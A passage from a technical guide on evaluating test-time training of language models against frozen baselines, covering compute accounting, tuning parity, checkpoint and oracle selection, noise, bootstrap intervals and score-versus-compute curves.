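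TTT-Discover avoids most of this difficulty because 512 attempts use the same adapter at each step. A method that trains a new adapter for every puzzle and then makes only a few attempts can batch much less of its work. Two TTT methods with equal FLOPs can therefore take quite different amounts of GPU time.

Prices reflect the provider's margin and discounts as well as the cost of hardware. Huynh, writing for a cloud-computing vendor, estimates that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw computing time for small models that customers could run themselves. Tinker can also charge different prices for the same compute, because it bills a forward pass requested through the training interface at the training rate, even without a backward pass. At the later rates, the forward pass for the drift penalty would cost $161 if billed as prompt reading and $358 if billed as training.

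### Time, scorer runs and memory

Weight updates take longer than their FLOPs suggest because they have to happen in order. Thinking Machines' *Tinker* describes the usual cycle: sample answers, score them, compute the gradients, update the weights and load the new weights for sampling. TTT-Discover trained only on attempts from its latest weights, so each of its 50 steps had to wait for the previous one. Best-of-n can make all its attempts at once with enough machines.

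Slow scorers widen this gap. TTT-Discover let each program run for up to 1,100 seconds on some mathematics tasks. If at least one program in every step reached the limit, the system would spend about 15 hours waiting for scores. Best-of-n could finish its scoring in 18 minutes with enough processors. Frozen search with state reuse also has to wait between rounds, so matching wall-clock time (the time from start to finish) favours best-of-n over both. The result also depends on how many machines each arm may use.

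Running the scorer can cost as much as sampling from the model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues gave each mathematics program two processors and, according to the main text of their paper, ten minutes. If every program used its full allowance, 25,600 of them would take about 8,500 processor-hours. At an assumed four cents per processor-hour, that is $341, compared with $194 for sampling at the January rates. Many programs finish early, so the $341 is an upper limit.

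Including the scorer reduces the number of extra attempts that the frozen arm receives, because every one of those attempts needs scoring. Let s be the cost of sampling an attempt, c the cost of scoring it and u the cost of training on it:

Matched frozen attempts = n × (s + c + u) / (s + c)

At January prices, and using the upper limit for scoring, 25,600 adapted attempts correspond to about 38,000 frozen ones. Leaving scoring out of the count gave 59,000 frozen attempts. FLOPs are a poor unit for scoring because CPU and GPU operations differ greatly in price and speed. The evaluator can convert CPU and GPU use to dollars or report CPU time separately.

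Memory limits which methods a machine can run, and it doesn't add up over time as compute does. Sampling requires memory for the model's weights and a cache of earlier tokens for each attempt. Training also requires memory for activations, gradients and optimiser state. Adam, the optimiser that TTT-Discover used, stores two extra numbers for every trained weight. A LoRA adapter keeps the gradients and optimiser state small, but the activations for a long text can still be large. A machine with enough memory to run a model but not to train it can't be used for TTT, however long it runs.

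| Unit | What matching it holds equal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | The number of tries at the task | Weight updates and the length of each attempt |
| Tokens | The amount of text processed | The higher cost of training on a token |
| FLOPs | The model's arithmetic | Hardware efficiency and most scorer programs |
| Wall-clock time | The wait for a result | The number of machines |
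| Dollars | Spending | Price changes unrelated to the computation |
| Memory | The size of machine required | How long the machine runs |

FLOPs are the best default for judging whether the updates were a good use of compute, because they don't depend on a provider's prices or on how well its software runs. Dollars and time are more relevant to what someone could do within a budget or deadline. If evaluators publish the underlying counts (attempts; tokens read, generated and trained on; and scorer time), readers can convert them into whichever unit they need.

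The choice of unit matters only if it changes the winner. For TTT-Discover, the frozen model gets 25,600 attempts if the comparison matches samples, and about 144,000 if it matches dollars at the price of the cheapest delayed samples. If the adapted system still leads when the frozen model gets 144,000 attempts, or the frozen model already leads with 25,600, the winner is the same under all of these units. If the lead changes somewhere in between, the winner depends on the unit, and a claim about which is better is incomplete without it.

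### Costs paid before the test

Some methods require preparation before any test task. An evaluator may first fine-tune the model on similar problems, or use meta-training to find starting weights that adapt well in a few gradient steps. Published compute counts may omit this preparation, as Wu and colleagues' did.

Compute that both arms share, such as the model's original training, cancels out. Initial fine-tuning also cancels if the frozen arm starts from the same fine-tuned model, and the comparison then measures only what the test-time updates add. But meta-training may produce weights that work well after adaptation and poorly without it. In that case, the evaluator should include the original model as a second frozen arm and count the meta-training compute on the adapted side.

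How much to charge depends on reuse. If the preparation serves a single task, the whole cost belongs to that task. If it serves many, each can carry an equal share. Let U be the one-off cost, a the cost of adapting to and answering one task, and b the cost at which a frozen model reaches the same score. If b is greater than a, the adapted system becomes cheaper overall once the number of tasks M satisfies:

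M > U / (b − a)

Suppose that meta-training takes 10²⁰ FLOPs, the adapted system uses 2 × 10¹⁶ per task, and the frozen model needs 6 × 10¹⁶ per task to match its score. The two use the same total compute at 2,500 tasks. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the adapted system uses 22 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs per task with meta-training included, much more than the frozen model. Over 10,000 tasks, that figure falls to 3 × 10¹⁶, half that of the frozen model.

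The size of a benchmark is a poor choice for M, the number of questions that share the upfront compute, because it depends on how many questions someone happened to write. Reporting the break-even number of questions avoids having to guess how often people will reuse the preparation. If the control's compute per question, b, is no greater than the adapted system's, a, the adapted system never saves enough compute to offset its preparation.

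Amer, Dialameh and colleagues (2026), in *FLOP-Efficient Training*, derive a similar bound for a different trade. They stop a model's original training early and make up the lost accuracy by sampling more answers during use. Stopping early saves compute overall as long as:

Tokens processed in use ≤ 6(1 − r) / (λ − 1) × tokens in full training

Here r is the fraction of the full run's training compute that the shortened run uses, and λ is how many times more compute each use then requires. For a full run of three trillion tokens, with r = 0.4 and λ = 8, the limit is 1.54 trillion tokens.

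The 6 in this formula assumes that training on a token takes six times as much compute as processing it at inference. The usual rules, 6N for training and 2N for inference, give a ratio of three, which halves the limit to 0.77 trillion tokens. A developer who expected to process one trillion tokens would therefore stop training early with a ratio of six but complete it with a ratio of three. For TTT-Discover, a ratio of six would make total compute seven times that of sampling alone, equivalent to about 179,000 attempts by the frozen model. A compute-matched claim therefore has to include its counting rule.

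Another option is to count upfront and test-time compute separately. Roberts and colleagues set one limit for training a model and another for using it. The second limit, 140 billion FLOPs per token, covers one sample from a model with 70 billion weights or 70 samples from a model with one billion. This works well when training finishes before the test. For TTT, the updates made during the test have to share a budget with sampling, but meta-training can be counted separately.

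Frozen arms also use compute upfront. A reward model needs training, and a search method may need many trial runs before it works well. The evaluator should count this compute by the same rule as the adapted arm's preparation.

What else to count depends on the purpose of the comparison. A developer deciding whether to build a TTT system should include meta-training, because it has not yet spent that compute. An assessor who wants to know what an outsider could do with a released model should first check whether the prepared starting weights are public. If they are, the outsider needs compute only for adapting and sampling; otherwise, the outsider must also prepare the weights or work without them.

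## Tuning, selecting and repeating runs fairly

Two arms can have the same compute and information and still get unequal treatment. An evaluator may tune the training for weeks but run the frozen model on its default settings, compare one arm's best result with the other's typical result, or mistake a lucky run for a real difference. Each of these errors can produce a gap as large as the gains TTT studies report.

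### Equal tuning effort

The adapted arm needs a learning rate, a number of gradient steps and an adapter size. The frozen arm needs a prompt, a limit on reasoning length, a temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks each token) and search settings such as the number of attempts per round. The adapted arm needs most of these too, because it also writes answers.

*Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants whose developers had mostly tested them at one learning rate or over a narrow range. When a one-billion-parameter Gemma model was trained on mathematics at a learning rate of 0.0002, a variant called PiSSA scored 20.7% and ordinary LoRA 17.5%, but at 0.0011 PiSSA scored 15.5% and LoRA 19.8%. With each method at its own best rate, PiSSA scored 20.7% and LoRA 20.5%. Of the 64 earlier LoRA papers that Lee and colleagues checked,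 46 used a fixed learning rate.

TTT can be just as sensitive to tuning. When Barnes lowered the learning rate tenfold, the best checkpoint's score rose from 42.5% to 55.0%, though with only one seed.

A frozen model's score also depends on its settings. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models on three mathematics benchmarks and found that temperature alone could change a score by up to 15 points. Cutting answers short or leaving out the model's usual prompt format also lowered scores. They also retested several models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning. The developers of one family, Open-RS, had reported gains of 10 to 15 points. In the retest, its three versions scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME 2024, a 30-question competition, which was well within the noise of the original model's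 28.7%.

Using the same temperature for both arms isn't necessarily fair. Best-of-n benefits from varied attempts, so its best temperature may be higher than that of a single attempt, and training can change which temperature works best. What the arms should share is the tuning effort:

1. Set aside tuning tasks that resemble the test tasks, and choose every setting on them.
2. Write down the settings and ranges to try for each arm.
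3. Give both arms the same number of trials. A trial runs one combination of settings on all the tuning tasks at the full matched budget.
4. If the best value lies at the edge of its range, extend the range, and give the other arm the same number of extra trials.
5. Fix the winning settings before running the test tasks.
6. Report the ranges, the number of trials and the compute they used.

*Big Claims, Small Margins* (2026), a re-examination of language models for graph data, used 50 tuning trials and recommends the same tuning budget for simple baselines as for the new method. With 20 tuning tasks, 50 trials would take 1,000 task runs per arm, twice as many as a test on 500 tasks. The evaluator should therefore report tuning as one-off compute, separate from the test budget. If there is only enough compute for a few trials, most of those in the adapted arm should go to the learning rate,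 since Lee and colleagues found that it mattered much more than batch size.

Giving both arms the same number of trials doesn't guarantee that they are equally well tuned. The adapted arm usually has more settings, so 50 trials explore them less thoroughly. On the other hand, a TTT method's designers have often already tuned it informally for months. Reporting the best tuning score after 10, 25 and 50 trials lets readers see whether either arm was still improving when the trials ended.

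### Selecting attempts and checkpoints

An oracle picks the best attempt using information that nobody would have in practice. Suppose a model answers a competition question 64 times and the evaluator uses the answer key to find a correct answer. This measures pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts is right, but a user without the key could not pick out that answer. A user could instead select an answer by majority vote or with a reward model. For code speed, a user could also choose the fastest program by timing each one. For the main result, both arms should use a selection rule that a user could apply. An evaluator can add oracle scores for both arms to show how much a better selection rule could improve the results.

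A more basic mistake is to compare the average attempt of one arm with the best attempt of the other. In this invented example, each arm makes 16 attempts per task. The frozen model succeeds in 10% of attempts on every task. One adapted model succeeds in 15% of attempts on every task, and another succeeds in 30% of attempts on half the tasks and never on the rest.

| | Successful attempts | Tasks with at least one success in 16 |
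|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 10% | 81% |
| Adapted model, even gain | 15% | 93% |
| Adapted model, uneven gain | 15% | 50% |

The first adapted model is better than the frozen model on both measures, but comparing its 15% average success per attempt with the frozen model's 81% of tasks solved makes training look disastrous. The second adapted model has a higher average success per attempt than the frozen model but solves far fewer tasks, so even when both models are scored on the same measure, either can come out ahead depending on which measure is used.

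In Hochlehnert and colleagues' results, a model's lead over its original version depended on the number of attempts allowed. On AIME 2024, DeepScaleR led by 9.0 points with one attempt but only 0.2 with ten, while s1.1-7B's lead grew from 5.7 points to 13.5. The evaluator should choose the measure in advance, based on how people would use the system.

Training also lets the evaluator choose among checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points. Suppose training has no effect and accuracy stays at 50%. If the evaluator tests ten checkpoints, each with an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest score will be about 4.6 points too high on average. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, compared the best-scoring checkpoint with one at a fixed training budget. Picking the best added 1.98 points for the baselines and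 1.71 for the new method. Some of that gain may be real improvement, but a frozen arm has no checkpoints to choose from, so it can't benefit from the same selection.

The problem is worse when a method trains separately on each task. If the evaluator saves ten checkpoints, takes one answer from each and counts the task as solved when any answer is right, the result is a pass@10 score. For a fair comparison, the frozen model would also need ten attempts, scored the same way against the answer key.

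The simplest usable rule is to use the tuning tasks to choose a fixed number of steps. *AIPO* (2026) instead tested every method every ten steps on the same held-out validation questions and kept the checkpoint with the best score. Such rules often miss the best checkpoint. In 12 comparisons in *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), the last checkpoint gave the best result twice, and the one chosen by validation reward never did. The adapted arm's score should include this loss, because a user would face it too.

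If a scorer is available during the test, the system can keep the best attempt from all checkpoints. This selection method is usable as long as all the attempts count towards the budget.

### Noise from sampling, training and tasks

A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices. Changing the sampling seed gives different answers from the same weights, while changing the training seed gives different weights. The choice of tasks is a third source of noise, because the other arm might score higher on another equally good set.

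Sampling noise is large on small benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on AIME 2024, where each question is worth 3.3 points, varied by up to 15 points across 20 seeds. They advise using at least ten seeds for benchmarks of this size. Larger benchmarks are less noisy, but *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) still found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points in 60,000 attempts on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Some noise remained even at temperature zero.

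Some benchmarks are less variable. *DERELAB* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, drew its questions 20 times with different seeds and found that scores and rankings barely changed. Evaluators therefore have to measure the noise on their own tasks.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) trained a LoRA adapter for a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed. The scores differed more between seeds than they did after any change to the data or training recipe in the study. That study used ordinary fine-tuning, but a short test-time run may be just as unstable. Barnes's TTT scores had a standard deviation of 11.3 points across seeds, compared with 3.2 for the frozen model.

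Drawing more answers from one adapted model can't reveal this variation. If the evaluator trains R times on a task and samples K answers after each run, the variance of the average score on that task is:

Variance = σ_T² / R + σ_S² / (R × K)

Here σ_T² is the variance between training runs and σ_S² is the variance between answers from the same trained model. Suppose they are 0.05 and 0.20. One training run with 16 answers gives a variance of 0.0625, or a typical error of 25 points on the task. Four runs with four answers each give 0.025, or 16 points, from the same number of answers. With a single run, the typical error stays above 22 points however many answers the evaluator samples.

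These errors partly cancel over many tasks if each task has its own independent training run. They don't cancel when one adapter serves the whole test, as in TTRL, or when all tasks start from the same meta-trained weights. Wang (2025) explains in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that sampling noise is independent from question to question, but a training seed can raise or lower many scores together. When tasks share training, an evaluator therefore has to repeat that training as well.

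### A paired bootstrap over tasks

Some tasks are easy for both arms and others hard for both. A paired analysis removes much of this shared variation by comparing the arms task by task. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends it whenever two models answer the same questions. The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty by imitating the selection of a new set of tasks:

1. Run both arms on all N tasks, and repeat each arm's full procedure several times, including the training.
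2. For each task, average each arm's repeats and subtract the frozen score from the adapted score. Call the difference dᵢ.
3. Draw N tasks at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Keep each task's two arms together.
4. Average the differences for the drawn tasks.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 10,000 times.
6. Sort the 10,000 averages. The values that cut off the lowest and highest 2.5% form a 95% interval for the gain.

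Suppose the adapted arm leads by 5 points on 100 tasks, and the per-task differences have a standard deviation of 40 points. The standard error is 40 / √100 = 4 points. The 95% interval runs from about −3 to 13, so the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a large gain.

The interval includes sampling and training noise that is independent between tasks, because this noise makes the differences more variable, but it does not include noise from a shared adapter. If several tasks are variants of one puzzle, the evaluator should draw the whole group together in step 3. Miller found that ignoring such groups could understate standard errors by a factor of three.

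Averaging repeated measurements can make a real difference much easier to detect. Wang compared two training methods on SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per task, the gap was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised the gap to 3.5 standard errors.

An interval that includes zero doesn't prove that the arms are equal. To claim equality, the evaluator can set a margin in advance, such as 2 points either way, and check that the whole interval lies inside it.

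In early 2026, the US standards agency NIST sought comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks. According to the trade outlet Executive Gov, the draft recommends measuring uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors. In a separate NIST report, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) use statistical models to estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation.

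### How many tasks a 5-point difference requires

Miller gives a formula for the number of independent tasks:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A² / K_A + σ_B² / K_B) / δ²

The difference to detect is δ, here 0.05. The two z values are 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate and 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. ω² measures how much the true gain varies between tasks. For arms A and B, σ² is the variance between repeats on the same task and K the number of repeats. Miller's illustrative values are ω² = 1/9 and σ² = 1/6 for both arms. With one repeat:

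n = 7.85 × (1/9 + 1/6 + 1/6) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,396

| Repeats of each arm per task | Tasks needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,396 |
| 4 | 611 |
| 10 | 454 |
| Unlimited | 349 |

Each repeat of the adapted arm includes new training. If training accounts for a third of that arm's variance, and the evaluator trains once and samples ten answers, the test needs 611 tasks instead of 454. For best-of-n or search, each repeat runs the whole procedure at its full budget.

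These numbers depend on the assumed variances, which should be replaced with estimates from a pilot run. Still, 30 questions are clearly too few, because under the same assumptions even unlimited repeats would only make differences of about 17 points or larger detectable.

Expensive methods can't meet this standard. At $500 per problem, four repeats on 611 tasks would cost about $1.2 million for the adapted arm alone. Studies of a few open problems can still make claims about those problems only. Wang notes that this removes the noise from choosing tasks but not the noise between runs, so these studies can still require many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) estimated that telling coding agents apart on its task would take between 39 and 113 runs of each agent.

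### Symptoms of an unfair comparison

Running both arms with the updates switched off is a useful check that takes little compute. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a similar null test, which compares two samples from the same model and should find no difference. In Barnes's second set of tasks, the TTT arm scored 17.5% before its first update, while the frozen arm scored 36.9%. Training lowered the TTT score by only 1.2 points, so nearly all of the final gap had some other cause.

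Another check is to compare the frozen arm's score with published scores for the same model. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt by Chandak and colleagues to replicate seven papers on reinforcement learning. The claimed gains disappeared because the papers had reported much lower scores for the original models than those published elsewhere.

| Symptom | Likely fault |
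|---|---|
| A gap exists before the first weight update | The arms differ in prompt, sampling settings, scoring or starting weights |
| The frozen model scores well below its published result | Wrong prompt format, short output limit or poor tuning |
| Many attempts in one arm stop at the output limit | The limit cuts off answers that the model could have finished |
| The best setting lies at the edge of the range tried | The tuning range was too narrow |
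| The winner changes with the learning rate or temperature | At least one arm is far from its best settings |
| One score counts attempts and the other counts tasks | The comparison sets an average attempt against a best attempt |
| A score depends on choosing answers with the hidden key | Oracle selection |
| The gain appears at one checkpoint and vanishes at the next | The evaluator chose the checkpoint by its test score |
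| The gain disappears with a new training seed | Too few training runs |
| Error bars are narrow although there are few tasks | The analysis treated repeated answers as separate tasks, or ignored the choice of tasks |

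## Plotting score against compute for adapted and frozen systems

Which system scores higher can depend on the compute budget. Snell and colleagues compared two frozen methods on competition mathematics and found that beam search, which grades partial solutions and extends only the best ones, beat best-of-n when each question had few attempts but lost to it when each had many. A test at one budget would have missed this reversal, which evaluators can catch by plotting score against total compute for both the adapted and frozen systems.

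### Building the two curves

The horizontal axis shows total compute per task, including weight updates, on a logarithmic scale. A convenient unit is the compute used by one attempt by the frozen model, so a budget of 64 covers 64 attempts. Budgets of 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,024 make a reasonable grid, with extra points where the curves are close together. The frozen curve should extend well past the adapted system's budget, because the frozen model may need several times as much compute to reach the same score.

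At each budget, the evaluator tries several settings on the tuning tasks and keeps the best one, because the best setting changes with the budget. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with one attempt and 0.8 with 100. A curve drawn at a single temperature would understate the model's score at one end or the other. Drawing a curve for each setting and taking the highest point at each budget gives the upper envelope, or frontier. The evaluator fixes the settings before running the test tasks.

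The adapted system has to divide its budget between training and answering, so it has more settings to try. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, studied a similar division in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a model trains on thousands of mathematics problems before any test. They counted compute in rollouts:

Total rollouts = problems per step × rollouts per problem × number of steps

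With few rollouts per problem, the model improved quickly and then levelled off. Larger numbers did better at higher budgets, but only up to a point, since 512 rollouts per problem stayed on the frontier even when the researchers tried 2,048. A TTT system tuned for 50 steps may therefore look worse than it should at a budget that allows only ten.

Cheng and colleagues built each curve from "record-breaking" checkpoints, the earliest to reach a new high on validation problems. They grouped scores into bins to limit the effect of noise. For a test-time training comparison, scoring the chosen checkpoints again on fresh answers is safer.

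Some adapted systems can also vary the weights between answers to the same query. In *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), a second network proposes several weight updates for a query, and each answer comes from a differently adapted model. This method was competitive with, and often better than, drawing repeated answers from one adapted model. An adapted frontier for such a system should include both sampling methods.

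Every point on the adapted curve should include at least one weight update. If points with no updates were allowed, the adapted frontier would never fall below the frozen one, even where TTT is a worse use of compute. The adapted curve therefore starts further to the right, at the compute needed for the smallest update plus one answer.

### Estimating best-of-n from one pool of attempts

The evaluator does not have to run best-of-n separately at every budget. Suppose the frozen model makes n attempts at a task and c of them are correct. Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k as:

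pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, so the fraction is the share of those choices that contain no correct attempt. Chen and colleagues drew 200 attempts per task and estimated pass@k for k up to 100.

If one of ten attempts is correct, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. Putting the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k instead gives 41%. Chen and colleagues show that this second method is biased. Its result is too low on average, because overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating p by the same amount lowers it.

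Pass@k equals the best-of-k score only if the scorer always selects a correct attempt when there is one. Chen and colleagues' best model produced at least one correct program in 100 attempts on 77.5% of tasks. When they picked the program with the highest average probability per token, it was correct on only 44.5% of tasks.

The gap between pass@k and the score of a selected answer can grow with the sampling budget. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) sampled up to 10,000 answers per MATH question from an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. Between 100 and 10,000 answers, pass@k rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, while the score of the answer chosen by voting or a reward model rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% at best. A frozen curve drawn from pass@k would therefore show more than twice the score that a user could obtain with these selection methods.

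Program tests are better scorers but imperfect. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of software-repair tasks, had tests that gave inconsistent results on the same solution. They also found that 35 of the 122 problems they checked in CodeContests, a set of competition programming problems, had tests that rejected some correct solutions.

A single pool of attempts can still produce the curve when the scorer makes mistakes. The evaluator sorts the n attempts from the lowest rating to the highest and lets qᵢ be the true score of the attempt at rank i:

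Expected best-of-k score = Σ qᵢ × C(i − 1, k − 1) / C(n, k), summed from i = k to n

The fraction is the probability that the attempt at rank i has the highest rating among k attempts drawn at random. If the scorer is perfect and each qᵢ is 0 or 1, the formula reduces to pass@k. It also works when q is a quantity such as program speed.

Both formulas assume independent attempts from the same weights. In search with state reuse, later attempts depend on earlier ones, and TTT changes the weights between attempts, so both methods require a full run at each budget.

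### The frozen-equivalent budget

The frozen-equivalent budget is the smallest amount of compute at which the frozen frontier reaches the adapted system's score. Dividing it by what the adapted system spent gives a ratio:

Ratio = frozen-equivalent budget / adapted budget

A ratio of 3 means the frozen model needs three times as much compute as the adapted system to reach the same score, and a ratio below 1 means it needs less. Barnes reports a similar measure, "equivalent K", which counts the frozen model's attempts instead of compute.

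A horizontal line from the adapted system's point meets the frozen curve at the budget the frozen model needs to match its score. Dividing that budget by the adapted system's budget gives the ratio. If the adapted system scores 60% at a budget of 64, and the frozen model scores 56% at 128 and 64% at 256, the line meets the frozen curve halfway between the frozen model's two points on the logarithmic axis, at 128 × √2 ≈ 181. The ratio is 181/64, or about 2.8.

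The frozen curve may flatten before it reaches the adapted score. Suppose the adapted score is 60%, the frozen model levels off at 55%, and the largest budget tested is 1,024. The evaluator should report that the frozen method did not reach 60% by 1,024, so the ratio is greater than 16. The evaluator should not call the ratio infinite, because nobody tested larger budgets. Plotting pass@k alongside the score also helps. If pass@k keeps rising while the score stays flat, the frozen model is producing correct answers that the scorer fails to select, and a better scorer might remove the advantage of TTT.

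The frozen curve may instead pass the adapted score and level off above it. The ratio then leaves out the higher scores that only the frozen model reached, so the evaluator should also report the difference in score at equal compute. If the frozen model is already ahead at a budget of 1, the ratio in this example is at most 1/64. If both systems reach 100%, the evaluator should compare them at a lower score, such as 90%, or on harder tasks.

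A nearly flat frozen curve makes the ratio unreliable. An error of four points in the adapted score changes the ratio by a factor of 1.4 where the curve rises eight points per doubling of compute, but by a factor of 16 where it rises one point per doubling. The evaluator can get an interval from the paired bootstrap by recalculating the ratio for each resampled set of tasks. If the frozen curve fails to reach the adapted score in more than 2.5% of the resamples, a 95% interval has no upper limit.

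One ratio may not describe the whole curve either. Brown and colleagues plotted pass@k for models of different sizes from the same family and found S-shaped curves with similar slopes, shifted sideways from one another. If frozen and adapted models behaved the same way, the ratio would be about the same at every score. But training can change a curve's slope as well as its position, so the ratio should be calculated for at least two or three scores.

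### How much adaptation has to improve each attempt

Suppose a frozen model solves a task in 2% of its attempts and the budget covers 64. With a perfect scorer, its chance of success is 1 − 0.98^64, or about 73%. Now suppose that adaptation costs as much as 48 attempts, which leaves 16 for the adapted model. To draw level, the adapted model needs a success rate q for which:

(1 − q)^16 = 0.98^64

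q = 1 − 0.98^(64/16) ≈ 7.8%

Adaptation has to raise the success rate almost fourfold because it leaves a quarter of the attempts. In general, if the budget covers n frozen attempts and adaptation leaves m, the required rate is 1 − (1 − p)^(n/m). The requirement rises steeply as adaptation uses up more of the budget:

| Cost of adaptation, in attempts | Attempts left | Success rate needed per attempt |
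|---|---|---|
| 16 | 48 | 2.7% |
| 32 | 32 | 4.0% |
| 48 | 16 | 7.8% |
| 56 | 8 | 14.9% |
| 60 | 4 | 27.6% |

The calculation treats the 48 units as pure overhead. In reinforcement learning, part of that compute goes to sampling attempts to train on, and those attempts might succeed too. With a LoRA adapter, sampling an attempt and training on it takes about three times the compute of sampling alone, so 48 units cover 16 training attempts. If each of those counts as a try with a 2% chance of success, the adapted model needs a success rate of only 5.9% per attempt on its last 16 attempts to match the frozen model.

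Training on a single task's own attempts is more promising when the scorer gives partial credit or measures something like speed than when it only reports pass or fail. The chance that at least one of the 16 training attempts passes is 28%. If none passes, their equal grades give the model little to learn from, and if one does, the task is already solved.

### Tasks that the frozen model almost never solves

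When the frozen success rate is close to zero, extra attempts achieve little and adaptation can help far more. If the frozen model solves a task once in 10,000 attempts, its chance of success with 64 attempts is 0.6%. With 16 attempts, the adapted model still needs only about four times the frozen model's success rate per attempt to draw level. If adaptation raises that rate to 5%, 16 attempts succeed 56% of the time, and the frozen model would need about 8,200 attempts to match that, or 128 times the 64 it has.

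An average over tasks can hide such a gain. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easier tasks and 50 hard ones. The frozen model solves the easier tasks in 10% of its attempts and the hard ones in 0.01%. Adaptation uses 48 units of compute and raises these rates to 12% and 1%. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with a perfect scorer.

| Total budget | Easier tasks: frozen | Easier tasks: adapted | Hard tasks: frozen | Hard tasks: adapted | Average: frozen | Average: adapted |
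|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 | 99.7 | 64.0 | 0.6 | 7.7 | 50.1 | 35.9 |
| 64 | 99.9 | 87.1 | 0.6 | 14.9 | 50.3 | 51.0 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 1.3 | 55.2 | 50.6 | 77.6 |
| 256 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 2.5 | 87.6 | 51.3 | 93.8 |

At a budget of 64, the average scores of the adapted and frozen models are less than a point apart, although the adapted model does 13 points worse on the easier tasks and 14 points better on the hard ones. The average curves also cross, so a study run only at 56 would correctly report that TTT fails at that budget, and one run only at 128 would correctly report a large gain.

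The frozen-equivalent budget is also misleading at 64 attempts. The frozen model needs about 194 attempts, three times as many, to close the 0.7-point gap, but a test on 100 tasks could not detect a difference that small.

Averaging success rates across tasks before calculating pass@k causes another error. The frozen model's average success rate over all 100 tasks is about 5%. Putting 5% into 1 − (1 − p)^64 gives 96%, but the true average pass@64 is 50.3%. Roberts and colleagues prove that computing pass@k from average accuracy never underestimates the true average and generally overestimates it. The evaluator should calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

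Plotting a separate curve for each difficulty level avoids most of these problems. Snell and colleagues (2024) sorted questions into five equal groups by how often their PaLM 2 model answered them correctly. These groups predicted the benefit of extra compute better than the benchmark's own difficulty labels did. Beam search and best-of-n performed similarly on average but very differently within the groups. On the two easiest groups, beam search got worse as its budget grew, possibly because it exploited errors in the scorer. It beat best-of-n on the next two groups, and neither method made meaningful progress on the hardest.

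The attempts used to sort tasks by difficulty should be separate from those used to plot the frozen curve. Some tasks look hard only because the model failed them by chance, and even an unchanged model would do better on them in a second set of attempts. If the frozen arm's test attempts define the groups, the adapted arm would tend to score higher than the frozen arm on the tasks labelled hard, even if adaptation had no effect.

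Hard tasks also determine the shape of the average curve. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved often follows an exponentiated power law, where k is the number of attempts and a and b are fitted constants, both negative:

Share solved ≈ exp(a × k^b)

This is puzzling at first, because the chance of failing a task with success rate p on all k attempts is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* If a benchmark has enough tasks with success rates near zero, the model keeps solving harder ones as k grows, and the sum of many exponential curves follows a power law. At large budgets, the frozen curve's slope depends almost entirely on those tasks. An adaptation method that helps only with them can make the curve much steeper without changing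 the score at small budgets.

### Optimising training and sampling together

Research on dividing compute between training and sampling began by comparing model sizes. Brown and colleagues replotted their results against FLOPs instead of attempts. On three of four benchmarks, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved more problems than the 70-billion-parameter one at every fixed budget, because it could make more attempts. On the fourth, CodeContests, the larger model almost always solved more problems for the same compute.

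Snell and colleagues compared a small model that used extra test-time compute with a model about 14 times larger that answered once. The larger model had taken more compute to train, so the small model could use the difference to answer questions. The more questions the models would answer over their lifetime, the less extra compute the small model got for each one. By their formula, it got about 258 times its usual test-time compute at the lightest load they considered and 16 times at the heaviest. The small model tended to do better on easy and intermediate questions and at light loads, while the larger model did better on hard questions and at heavy loads. The finding that more training helped most on hard questions fits the case for TTT, but the training here was pretraining on general text.

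In 2026, Roberts and colleagues described a method they call Train-to-Test scaling. It jointly optimises the number of weights N, training tokens D and attempts k to give the best score within separate limits on training compute (6ND) and test compute per token (2Nk).

They fitted the method to 106 models with between five million and 901 million weights. When attempts were counted, the best models were much smaller, and trained on far more tokens per weight, than the usual rule for a single attempt recommends. On LAMBADA, a word-prediction benchmark, a model with 37 million weights scored 49.9%, while the best model trained by the usual rule, with 455 million weights, scored 27.3% under the same two limits. Those limits allowed about 27 attempts for the smaller model and about two for the larger one. Fixing the number of attempts would have hidden this result, and researchers who fix the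 number of final answers in a TTT study can make the same mistake.

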